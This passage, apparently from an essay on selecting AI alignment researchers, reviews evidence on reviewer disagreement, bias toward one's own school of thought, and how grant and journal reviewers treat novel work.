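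Evaluators may also look for different skills for practical reasons. MATS found that interpretability mentors gave most weight to mathematics and research skills when they ranked applicants, while mentors working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. Two such mentors could rank the same applicants in opposite orders without either being wrong.

### Grant and conference reviewers

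Reviewers in older fields often don't agree much more. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process and compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of the same 25 applications. They found no agreement in the ratings or the critiques, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. A likely reason, according to one of the investigators quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), is that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

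The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so these reviewers had the hard task of ranking good proposals. But agreement was also low in an experiment where 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded.

Reviewers seem to find bad work easier to recognise than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap is due to chance, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones. But the low agreement on top applications is still a problem for a programme that takes one applicant in twenty, because its hardest decisions are all about strong candidates.

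NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Each accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so each rejected more than half of those the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed about roughly 35%. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, later looked up the papers' citation counts. Reviewers' scores predicted citations for the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, but not for the accepted ones.

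One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports high agreement among experts assessing applications to an EU research programme, even before they met to settle on a score. This may be partly because most of the applications were strong. When nearly every application gets a high score, reviewers' scores are close together even if the reviewers would rank the applications differently.

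The largest recent study falls between these extremes. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, of 0.50 to 0.65. Researchers commonly want at least 0.75. For single reviewers, earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite found only 0.17 to 0.37. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average score of k reviewers has reliability

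R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Setting R to 0.75 gives k = 3(1 − r)/r, so a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers for each application.

### Why low agreement is not proof of bias

Low agreement means that a single rating is weak evidence of a proposal's quality, but agreement rates don't show why ratings differ or whether reviewers have a viewpoint bias. If half a panel favours interpretability on principle and half favours behavioural testing on principle, pairs of reviewers choosing between the two kinds of proposal will agree about half the time. Tired reviewers choosing at random will agree just as often, with no viewpoint bias. If everyone on a panel favours interpretability on principle, they will agree every time, although all of them are biased.

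Noise is variation between evaluators' ratings that has no consistent direction. Hesselberg and colleagues use a broader classification by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise arises because some reviewers are harsher overall than others, pattern noise because reviewers are harsh about different kinds of work, and occasion noise because the same person might give a different score on another day. Viewpoint bias would look like pattern noise unless someone had recorded the reviewers' views, which would show that part of the apparent noise had a consistent direction.

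Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' stable tendencies explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. They attribute most disagreement to ambiguity in particular applications and the ordinary variability of human judgment. Viewpoint bias could still be present, because their measure picks up reviewers who differ from their colleagues on applications in general. A reviewer who is unfair only to one school of thought would differ on only some applications, and much of that effect would fall in the 55.2% that the model leaves unexplained. The researchers had data on reviewers' age, gender and specialist role but not on their schools of thought.

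Some differences in taste persist from one judgment to the next. *TIGER* (2026) trained AI models on individual people's ratings of research ideas and tested how well each model predicted further ratings. For one human rater, a model trained on that person's own ratings was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a model trained on another person's ratings. For the other rater, the figures were 80.0% and 74.6%. The two raters shared most of their taste, and a small part of the difference between them was stable. That part could reflect worldview or just a preference for simple experiments.

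A study of viewpoint bias would need to record worldview separately. Reviewers would answer questions about alignment before seeing any proposals, then score proposals from several competing agendas. Analysts could fit a model such as

score = quality of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + β × match + noise

where match is 1 if the proposal fits the reviewer's worldview and 0 if it doesn't. β is then the average advantage of agreeing with the reviewer. Random noise makes β harder to estimate but doesn't push it in either direction. Having some reviewers score the same proposals again a month later would show how often they disagree with themselves.

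A positive β could have explanations other than bias. Reviewers may know more about their own agenda and spot merits that others miss, and a well-supported worldview justifies a modest preference for projects that fit it. To separate these explanations, organisers could give reviewers two versions of a proposal that differ only in their conclusion, as in the swap test, and check whether the gap in scores is larger than the evidence warrants. Baig and colleagues share their ratings with safety researchers on request, so somebody could ask the ten judges about their worldviews. But with so few judges and such similar projects, the answers probably wouldn't settle the question.

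### Three yardsticks for taste

A test of taste needs right answers, and it is hard to say where they should come from when experts disagree this much. TASTE takes each answer from one confident researcher, so it rewards agreement with that researcher, and somebody with excellent but unusual judgment would do badly. A candidate with conventional judgment could also lose marks. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most comparisons with the opposing researchers went against the official answer, so siding with those researchers would have been marked wrong.

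Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, look instead at what a research community later publishes. They gave AI models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, had them write research proposals, and compared these with papers published in 2026. They broke each idea down into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and gave the most credit for matches on the rarer features. On average, the models reached only 18% of the human standard, which was set by scoring the 2026 papers against one another.

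This measure also rewards conformity, because the models earn credit for reaching the same ideas as everyone else, and a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score nothing. What a community publishes depends on funding, fashion and reviewers' opinions as well as on the merits of ideas.

Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and had eleven reviewers rate a sample of AI proposals and real papers without being told which were which. On expected success, AI proposals that matched no human idea scored 26 points out of 100 below the papers, while those that did match scored 15 points below. They conclude that most unmatched proposals were weak ideas and not missed opportunities. But the reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal was AI-written 86% of the time, which may have affected their scores. Resemblance to published work is also a poor measure of merit, since Llama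 4 Scout, the model that matched the most human ideas, received the lowest ratings for quality.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores AI models on the results of real experiments. Each model gets a fixed machine-learning problem and decides which experiments to run, while a separate AI does the coding so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The final score comes from performance on test data. The standard was the best human attempt, drawn from 24 experts, with at least two for each of the eight problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human scores with less than half the computing time.

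An experiment can score well on TasteVal without any reviewer liking it, because the score depends on whether the idea works. TasteVal therefore rewards conformity the least of the three yardsticks. This is possible because it leaves out the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn themselves count as part of research taste. They chose problems with quick feedback and clear measures of success.

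Alignment researchers disagree most about which problems matter, and TasteVal doesn't test problem choice. To test it against results, a funder would have to support some proposals it would normally reject and wait years to see which projects proved useful. Even then, people with different worldviews might disagree about which projects were useful.

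## Reviewers' preference for their own school of thought

Reviewers may disagree because they belong to different schools of thought and prefer work from their own. The sociologists of science Travis and Collins described this preference in 1991, after watching grant committees of the Science and Engineering Research Council, then a public funder of British research. They called it cognitive particularism. Critics of peer review had mostly worried about cronyism, in which reviewers favour their friends, former students or colleagues at the same university. Cognitive particularism requires no such tie, because a reviewer can favour a stranger who thinks as she does.

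### Camps on grant committees

Committee members knew about the camps in their field. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, quote some of their remarks about physics applications. One member dismissed a group of referees as "a club" that was slow to move with the times. A member asked for more reports on one application because all the referees came from a single camp and "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

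Travis and Collins argued that cronyism in the usual sense would have little effect on the overall direction of science. Suppose two equally good teams want to run the same interpretability project, and a reviewer gives the grant to the team her friend leads. This is unfair to the other team, but the project goes ahead. Now suppose that reviewers who believe in interpretability reject every proposal for behavioural testing. Nobody runs the tests that might have changed the reviewers' minds. A rule against reviewing one's friends wouldn't help, since the reviewers may never have met the applicants they prefer.

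The contrast is less sharp in a small field, where friends often share a school and a reviewer who helps her friends also helps their agenda. The committee talk is also weak evidence of bias. Members clearly suspected referees of favouring their own camp, but the referees may simply have recognised good work in their own speciality. An observer can't tell which without a separate measure of quality.

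### What panellists call excellence

For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed people who had served on funding panels in the social sciences and humanities. Some noticed that their idea of excellence followed their own interests. In a passage that Teplitskiy and colleagues quote, a panellist with no close tie to the applicant admired a project on food more than others on the panel did. The panellist suspected this might be because the project resonated with "my own life, my own interests", and saw a problem in excellence being in some ways "what looks most like you". Another panellist, who followed dance keenly, liked a proposal about dance.

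A love of dance isn't a school of thought, and these panellists may have been better placed than their colleagues to see what was good in the proposals. But they just found the proposals exciting, and neither describes doing anyone a favour.

Panels have norms that restrain these preferences. Lamont found that panellists expect one another to put personal tastes aside and defer to members who know the field. Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, describe a norm of judging each proposal by the standards of its own discipline, so an economist shouldn't mark down a historian for lacking a statistical model. Many panellists also try to spread awards across different groups. In University Affairs' *Peering behind the curtain of peer review*, Lamont estimates that about 35% of panellists used disciplinary or institutional diversity as a criterion, while roughly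 15% emphasised gender, race or ethnicity.

These norms probably work better between disciplines than within one. Historians and economists broadly accept that their standards differ, but two camps in alignment may disagree about which standards suit the same question. Asking a panel to use the appropriate standards doesn't resolve that disagreement. Deferring to specialists has a similar weakness, because the person who knows most about an interpretability proposal probably works on interpretability and may favor work in that field. She may also be the best judge of the proposal, a possibility that Li's study of NIH panels examined.

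Reviewers can agree on the criteria and still favour their own school of thought. In *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, Lee and Schunn (2011) argue that reviewers need background beliefs to judge the quality of a piece of work. When a whole community shares those beliefs, its members rarely criticise them because they are hard to notice. Some editors try to compensate. In Lee and Schunn's small survey of philosophy journals, half the editors gave some thought to choosing reviewers whose views opposed the author's, but about 63% sometimes relied on a single review to make a decision.

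### Neuroscience reviews and the co-author network

Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for a similar preference in real reviews, using the files on 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts that the journal PLOS ONE received in 2011 and 2012. PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not how novel or important it is. The researchers scored each reviewer's recommendation as 1 for rejection, 2 for major revision, 3 for minor revision or 4 for acceptance. They also measured how close each reviewer was to the manuscript's authors in the co-authorship network. A reviewer at distance 1 had written a paper with one of the authors, a reviewer at distance 2 had written one with an author's co-author, and the rest were further away.

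Comparing different reviews of the same manuscript rules out the possibility that reviewers close to a manuscript's authors were just given better manuscripts. In the first round of review, scores were about 0.11 points (12% of a standard deviation) more favorable for each step closer, after adjusting for how prominent and well connected the reviewers were. In a related model, co-authors recommend rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant reviewers 20.4%.

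Favouritism could explain why reviewers are kind to their co-authors, but it is a weaker explanation for why reviewers at distance 2, who had little to gain by helping the authors, scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers did. PLOS ONE also accepts around 70% of submissions and has no fixed number of places, so rejecting a rival's paper doesn't improve a friend's chances. Differences in taste for novelty shouldn't matter either, provided reviewers follow their instructions.

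Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore think that schools of thought account for much of the pattern. People who work together tend to share views about which methods and assumptions are sound. Neuroscientists disagree, for example, about whether research on single neurons misses what happens in networks, and about how far findings in mice apply to humans.

This argument is plausible but indirect, because Teplitskiy and colleagues never measured which school anyone belonged to. Authors could nominate reviewers at the time, and they had nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their work. They may have chosen some close reviewers because they expected a kind review, and the regressions don't adjust for this. The comparison also can't show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh.

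The effect is also small, since distance and the reviewers' prominence together explain less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript. But a small preference matters more if it keeps helping the same people. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that prominent scientists train and write with more people, so an editor who chooses reviewers for expertise alone will often send a prominent scientist's paper to an ally. An author from a small school will more often get an outsider.

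### Changing the results of a study

Researchers can rule out differences in quality by writing a study themselves and changing only its results. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) invited 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* to referee a short manuscript, and 67 did. The journal promoted behaviourist psychology, which makes heavy use of rewards. Critics had argued that rewarding a child for an activity can undermine the child's own interest in it, and most behaviourists denied this.

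The manuscript described an invented experiment in which preschool children received toy prizes for solving puzzles. Some referees read that these children did best at a follow-up after the prizes had stopped. For others, Mahoney swapped two labels on the graph and the matching data, so that the same children did worst. A third group saw the introduction and method but no results. The manuscript also had eight children divided into groups of three, a typing error Mahoney had overlooked. He later checked how many referees had noticed it.

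| | Results favour rewards | Results count against rewards | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology (0–6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution (0–6) | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation (0–6) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed the error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The gaps between the first two columns in methodology and recommendation are both large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Referees seem mostly to have penalised the unwelcome result, since a welcome one earned no better a recommendation than a manuscript with no results. The error is the most telling detail because it was equally wrong in every version, yet 3 of 12 referees caught it when they liked the results and 10 of 14 when they didn't. This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people look harder for flaws in arguments they disbelieve.

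The groups are so small that the true effects could be much larger or smaller. Mahoney's confidence interval for the methodology ratings runs from 0.34 to 3.78 points.

Two further groups of referees received ambiguous data with a discussion section that either defended or criticised rewards. But the referees wanted to reject both versions, and the one that defended rewards did no better. So stating the referee's own conclusion didn't help when the data didn't support it.

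Mahoney tested only one camp, so his referees may have preferred a treatment that worked to one that didn't, whatever their school. Reviewers do have such a preference. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a study. When the study reported a benefit instead of no difference, reviewers were more likely to recommend publication, gave the identical methods higher marks and found fewer errors. This preference explains at most part of Mahoney's result, because his unwelcome version reported a clear effect in the opposite direction rather than no effect.

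Koehler (1993) recruited both sides of a dispute. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. Each evaluated an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied whether the results supported telepathy and whether the methods were good, for example in how well the experiment separated the sender from the receiver. Both sides gave higher ratings to experiments that agreed with them. A general liking for positive results can't explain why sceptics preferred the negative ones. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but only marginally significantly so. The post gives no figure for the size of the effect.

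Still, sceptics have good reason to suspect a hidden mistake in an experiment that seems to show telepathy. Suppose that 30% of studies have a hidden flaw, and that sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 50% of the time. If a reviewer is 80% sure of her view, a study contradicting it has a 45% chance of being flawed, by Bayes' rule. A study supporting it has a 22% chance. If she is 50% sure, the chance is 30% for both. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore be reasonable where the evidence is strong, but alignment researchers seldom have evidence as strong as the case against telepathy. This reasoning also doesn't excuse Mahoney's referees for missing a visible error in the version they liked.

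### Changing the name on a statement

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. Each participant saw each statement with the name of a mainstream source, the name of a less mainstream one, or no name. Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, or 0.22 standard deviations. Removing the mainstream name lowered it by 0.41 points, or 0.35 standard deviations. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should reject a claim only on the basis of its substance.

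One of Javdani and Chang's statements was that economics had made little progress in closing its gender gap. When they attributed it to the left-leaning Diane Elson instead of Carmen Reinhart, a mainstream economist, men's agreement fell by 0.175 points, while women's hardly changed.

An author's name can be useful evidence about a claim that readers can't check for themselves. Javdani and Chang argue, however, that no objective measure shows the mainstream sources to be more credible. They also compared participants by political orientation, since the less mainstream sources tended to be further left. Switching to those sources lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and 0.36 among those on the far right. Removing the name affected agreement similarly across the political spectrum. Javdani and Chang conclude that the effect of switching sources mostly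 reflects ideology, while the effect of removing the name mostly reflects deference to authority.

The political gradient is good evidence that participants' own views affected how they treated a source. But economists on the far left didn't prefer the less mainstream names, as they should have if everyone favoured their own side. Prestige may have cancelled out their preference, or they may have been less biased. Economists on the right also agreed less with the statements even when every source was mainstream. Javdani and Chang call this a sign of ideological bias, but it could just be disagreement, since people with different politics will have different views on fairness and globalisation even if they assess each argument carefully.

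The "no name" result is harder to interpret because those participants also read a note saying that the researchers had left out the sources so that people would judge only the content. The note may have made them more critical. The participation rate was roughly 15%, and economists who took part may differ from those who didn't.

### From papers to people

No one in these experiments had to choose a colleague. A mentor sees far more of a fellow's work than a referee sees in one short manuscript, and she has to work with the person she chooses, which gives her a reason to be careful. But a forecast of someone's future research is less certain than a verdict on a finished experiment, so her own worldview can influence it more. A colleague who disagrees with her may also annoy her every week, while a referee can forget a paper he disagrees with.

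Studies of promotion are closer to the decisions that matter here. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues' summary, Bagues and colleagues found that evaluators in Italian universities favoured past co-authors and candidates from their own institution. These connections explained only 0.2% of the variation in the evaluators' decisions. The connections are also personal and institutional, so the evaluators could have been showing ordinary cronyism rather than a preference for their own school of thought.

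Some testimony suggests that economists hold unwelcome results against the people who publish them. Javdani and Chang quote an interview with the economist David Card, whose research found that raising the minimum wage had only a minor effect on employment. Card said the work "cost me a lot of friends", some of whom thought he had betrayed economics, and he gave this as one reason for leaving the topic. In a survey by the American Economic Association, 25% of economists reported discrimination or unfair treatment because of their research topics or political views. Some of them may have been wrong about the reason, since rejected candidates rarely learn what the committee said.

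If a bias as large as the one Javdani and Chang found carried over to selection, it would matter most where places are scarce. Suppose applicants' scores follow a normal distribution and a programme takes everyone above a cut-off that 5% would pass. An evaluator who marks dissenters down by 0.22 standard deviations reduces their chance of a place from 5% to about 3%. With a penalty as large as the one in Mahoney's experiment, their chance would be less than 1%.

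## Intellectual distance and the treatment of novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that evaluators in a medical grant competition gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, the opposite of what one might expect if reviewers favour their own school of thought. The evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which is a worry for anyone bringing an unfamiliar method to alignment.

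### A grant competition run as an experiment

A US medical school invited proposals for research on endocrine disease, and its administrators let Boudreau and colleagues redesign the first round. Each applicant worked alone and described an idea to investigate in about six pages. The school received 150 proposals and gave $2,500 to each of the top 12. A second round offered $1 million in seed grants.

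The evaluators were 142 medical researchers from the same university. Roughly a third had published on the disease, a third hadn't but had a co-author who had, and a third had no connection with it. Boudreau and colleagues randomly divided the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned each evaluator one block. This produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 evaluators per proposal. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought. The assignment was random, so specialists can't have given lower scores just because they received worse proposals.

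Intellectual distance means how far a proposal's subject matter lies from the evaluator's own expertise. To measure it, a librarian described each proposal with about 12 subject headings from a standard medical list of more than 26,000. Boudreau and colleagues then counted how often each heading appeared on the evaluator's own papers, and compared the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

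cos θ = (p · e) / (|p| |e|)

Here p is the proposal's list of headings and e is the evaluator's. The cosine is 1 if the same headings appear in the same proportions and 0 if the lists share no headings. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant by this measure.

A proposal's novelty score is the same for every evaluator. It is the share of the proposal's pairs of headings that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical articles. A proposal with 12 headings has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 11 of them were new, its score would be one sixth.

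Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Scores rose steadily with intellectual distance. After adjusting for how well each proposal did overall and how lenient each evaluator was, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest ones. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.5 points, but 0.86 is half the standard deviation that remains after the same adjustments.

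The estimated penalty for novelty was larger, at 2.67 points between the least and the most novel proposals, and came mostly from the most novel fifth. Among less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

This second estimate is much less secure, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the author's publication record, the length of the proposal and many other features, including its individual subject headings. They had this information for only 689 pairs, and because each proposal has a single novelty score, novelty varies across only about 50 proposals. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points and could easily have been zero. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that extra controls generally made the penalty bigger, since hidden differences in quality would more likely have made it shrink. That is a fair point,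 but the effect appears only after many adjustments to data on few proposals, so other studies need to confirm it.

### Why a specialist can be harsh and still partisan

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists were harsher because they could see more flaws. An outsider can often tell that a project is important without knowing why it might fail. For example, a proposal to catch deceptive AI models with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, may look sensible to an outsider. But someone who has built such probes may remember one that stopped working when she reworded the questions.

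Self-interest is another possible explanation, since a specialist may want to hold back a competitor. Boudreau and colleagues expected self-interested evaluators to be especially harsh on the closest proposals, or on those that were both close and novel, and they found neither pattern. But the test on close and novel proposals was too imprecise to rule much out. The evaluators also gave only scores, so nobody knows which flaws they noticed.

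This is compatible with cognitive particularism, the preference for one's own school, because researchers who work on the same topic can hold different views. One may believe that probes reveal the concepts a model actually uses, and another that they mostly pick up superficial patterns. Their papers would have much the same subject headings, so this measure would rate them as close, even though each may consider the other's work a waste of time.

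Suppose a specialist takes off 0.9 points for flaws an outsider would miss, then adds 0.5 if the applicant belongs to her school of thought or takes off another 0.5 if he belongs to a rival one.

| Evaluator | For extra flaws | For school of thought | Score compared with an outsider's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist from the applicant's school | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Specialist from a rival school | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

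If the specialists are evenly split between the schools, their scores are 0.9 points lower on average, about the gap that Boudreau and colleagues measured. The average would be the same if the specialists had no preference between schools, or one three times as strong. A study could detect the preference only by recording which school each evaluator and applicant belonged to.

This also helps explain why the PLOS ONE reviewers were kinder to authors near them in the co-authorship network, who probably shared their assumptions as well as their topic. Procedure could matter too. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Danielle Li's finding that NIH proposals citing members of the review committee were more likely to be funded, and note that those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together.

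As with the PLOS ONE reviews, nobody can tell whether the specialists were too harsh or the outsiders too generous. Boudreau and colleagues also warn that all their evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, who differ about as much as people in neighbouring subfields do. A philosopher and a software engineer who both assess alignment proposals may differ much more.

### What becomes of novel papers

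Evaluators would be right to mark down novel proposals if novel work usually achieved little. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant areas. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. They called a paper highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field.

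Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming a "big hit" (among the most-cited 1% of papers in the same field and year) than comparable papers with no new pair. That raises a 1% chance to about 1.4%. The citation counts of highly novel papers also varied more, so a funder backing such work should expect many disappointments.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to pull ahead. Novel papers received much of their recognition from other fields and were not necessarily highly cited in their own. An evaluator who judges a newcomer's two-year-old paper by its citations will therefore tend to underrate unusual work, even if she has no objection to it.

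Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an impact factor 18% lower, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that leading journals resist them. But they had data only on published papers. Researchers may have sent unusual work to smaller journals, perhaps because they expected leading ones to reject it, and journals that welcome interdisciplinary work may have lower impact factors.

### When reviewers see each other's scores

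Some committees share reviewers' scores before the final scores are due. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how seeing other scores affects evaluators in two medical grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Each evaluator scored a proposal, saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then change their own. Lane and colleagues had invented the other scores, so they contained no information about the proposal.

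Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Those who saw lower scores were also more likely to discuss the proposal itself in their explanations, often citing additional weaknesses. Others more often wrote that they stood by their judgment or agreed with their colleagues.

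Part of this difference may come from the scale. A reviewer who gives 8 out of 9 can lower her score much further than she can raise it, and only reviewers who gave high scores could be shown scores well below their own. Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 430 reviews with middling scores, which could have received either treatment. There the changes were nearly equal, at 0.63 points down and 0.56 up. The gap widened again, to 0.91 down and 0.51 up, when they compared several reviews by the same evaluator. So reviewers probably respond more to criticism than to praise, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

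Lane and colleagues argue that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths and obvious faults. This is an inference, because they didn't compare novel proposals with conventional ones. If one reviewer scores a proposal 7 and another scores it 3, and they respond to seeing each other's scores as the full sample did, the average falls from 5 to about 4.85. A proposal that both scored 5 stays at 5. Using the figures for middling scores instead, the first proposal loses only about 0.03 points.

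The argument also depends on novel work being more divisive. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader write in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that fund the best average scores tend to pass over novel ideas. Boudreau and colleagues, however, found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals. Evaluators seemed to agree that the most novel ones were worse.

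### Researchers who change field

People who change field often bring unfamiliar methods. In a 2025 study, Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty", in which the impact of scientists' research declines as they move further from their past work. They trace much of it to expertise, reputation and contacts that don't transfer to the new field. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee praises the data but thinks that Hill and colleagues underexplored the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards could partly explain the penalty. This worry is reasonable because novel papers collect their citations late.

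Lower impact could mean that a pivoting researcher's work is worse or that the new field undervalues it. Admissions data are closer to the judgments made about junior alignment researchers, who have less reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications to one large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the doctoral programme. After adjusting for grades, test scores, research experience and other characteristics, an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade point average had about the same effect.

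A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field may remove most of this penalty. In the main analysis, the penalty was 74% smaller for applicants with such a recommendation. That difference could have been due to chance, but it was statistically significant under two other measures of the change of subject. The referee can confirm that the applicant has already done some work in the field, but she may also reassure the committee just by belonging to the same field as its members.

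If committees had been holding these applicants to an unfairly high standard, the ones who got in should have outperformed their classmates, but they didn't. At any given time they were 10.7% less likely to graduate. They published and were cited about as much as the others, and they weren't overrepresented among the most successful students. This somewhat supports the committees' caution, though slow graduation may only mean that newcomers had courses to catch up on, and we can learn little from averages about the applicants who just missed a place.

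Changing direction may hurt a researcher less when the whole field is changing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of machine learning during the rise of deep learning, suggests that the relationship between adaptation and impact depends more on context in such periods. Scientists with less past success were the most likely to adapt.

### Journals that prefer novelty

The best evidence against a general penalty for novelty comes from journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including the prestigious biology journal *Cell*. They rated a manuscript as more novel when its reference list included pairs of journals that other papers rarely cited together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of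 manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

Editors were responsible for most of this preference. At the journals with review data, referees neither favoured nor penalised novel manuscripts much, and they disagreed no more about them than about others. When referees were equally enthusiastic, editors accepted more of the novel manuscripts. At *Cell*, the most novel fifth had an 18-point advantage at this final stage.

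Manuscripts whose typical pair of journals was most conventional also had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than those whose pair was least conventional, except at *Cell*. Outside *Cell*, the manuscripts most likely to be accepted seem to have been mostly familiar, with a few unusual combinations. Manuscripts that drew on a wide range of journals did worse overall, which may disadvantage people who work between fields.

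The study's weakness is that it excludes many rejected papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually needed a published version of a paper to calculate its novelty, so they left out most papers that never appeared anywhere. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing. If the missing papers were unusually novel, the true preference for novelty is smaller than the study found, or doesn't exist. Novelty still predicted acceptance among a smaller group of *Cell* submissions for which the researchers had the original manuscripts, which makes a complete reversal less likely.

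### Why ideas and finished papers fare differently

The studies look less contradictory next to each other.

| Study | What counted as novel | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Subject headings never combined before | Short proposals, before any results | Most novel fifth scored lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Cited journals never combined before | Published papers, through citations | More big hits, but later |
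| Teplitskiy and colleagues (49 journals) | Cited journals rarely combined | Finished manuscripts | Most novel fifth accepted more often |

Some of the difference comes from the measures. A manuscript can cite an unusual pair of journals while using an ordinary method, whereas a pair of subject headings that had never appeared together in 21 million articles may indicate something much stranger. All three measures count combinations of topics or sources, so a proposal could challenge a central belief of its field and still score as conventional. The measures would therefore miss most of the viewpoint disagreements in alignment.

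The stage of the research probably matters more. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which even unbiased reviewers prefer conventional ideas when awarding grants and novel ones when choosing papers. Suppose a reviewer thinks a conventional idea has an 80% chance of being right and a novel one 20%, and that an experiment supports a true idea 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A grant applicant has no result yet, so the conventional idea is the safer choice. After a positive result, Bayes' rule raises the conventional idea from 80% to 98% and the novel one from 20% to 80%. The novel paper changes the reviewer's belief far more, so a journal that aims to change readers' minds should prefer it.

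On this account, a low score for a novel proposal can be reasonable, unless the evaluator's worldview makes the idea seem less likely to her than the evidence warrants.

The setting also matters. An editor at *Cell* chooses from many finished papers and wants some that stand out, while a mentor with two places may just want projects she can supervise well.

Alignment evaluators often judge taste from proposals, and the evidence for a novelty penalty is stronger for proposals than for manuscripts. What applicants submit for Nanda's 12-hour research task is closer to a manuscript, since they have findings to report.

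### A newcomer and an insider

An evaluator who builds probes for deception might read two 300-word proposals. One is from an epidemiologist who wants to study how bad habits spread between AI agents, using the methods used to track an infection through a city. The other is from a researcher who has worked in alignment for two years and wants to make probes for deception more reliable.

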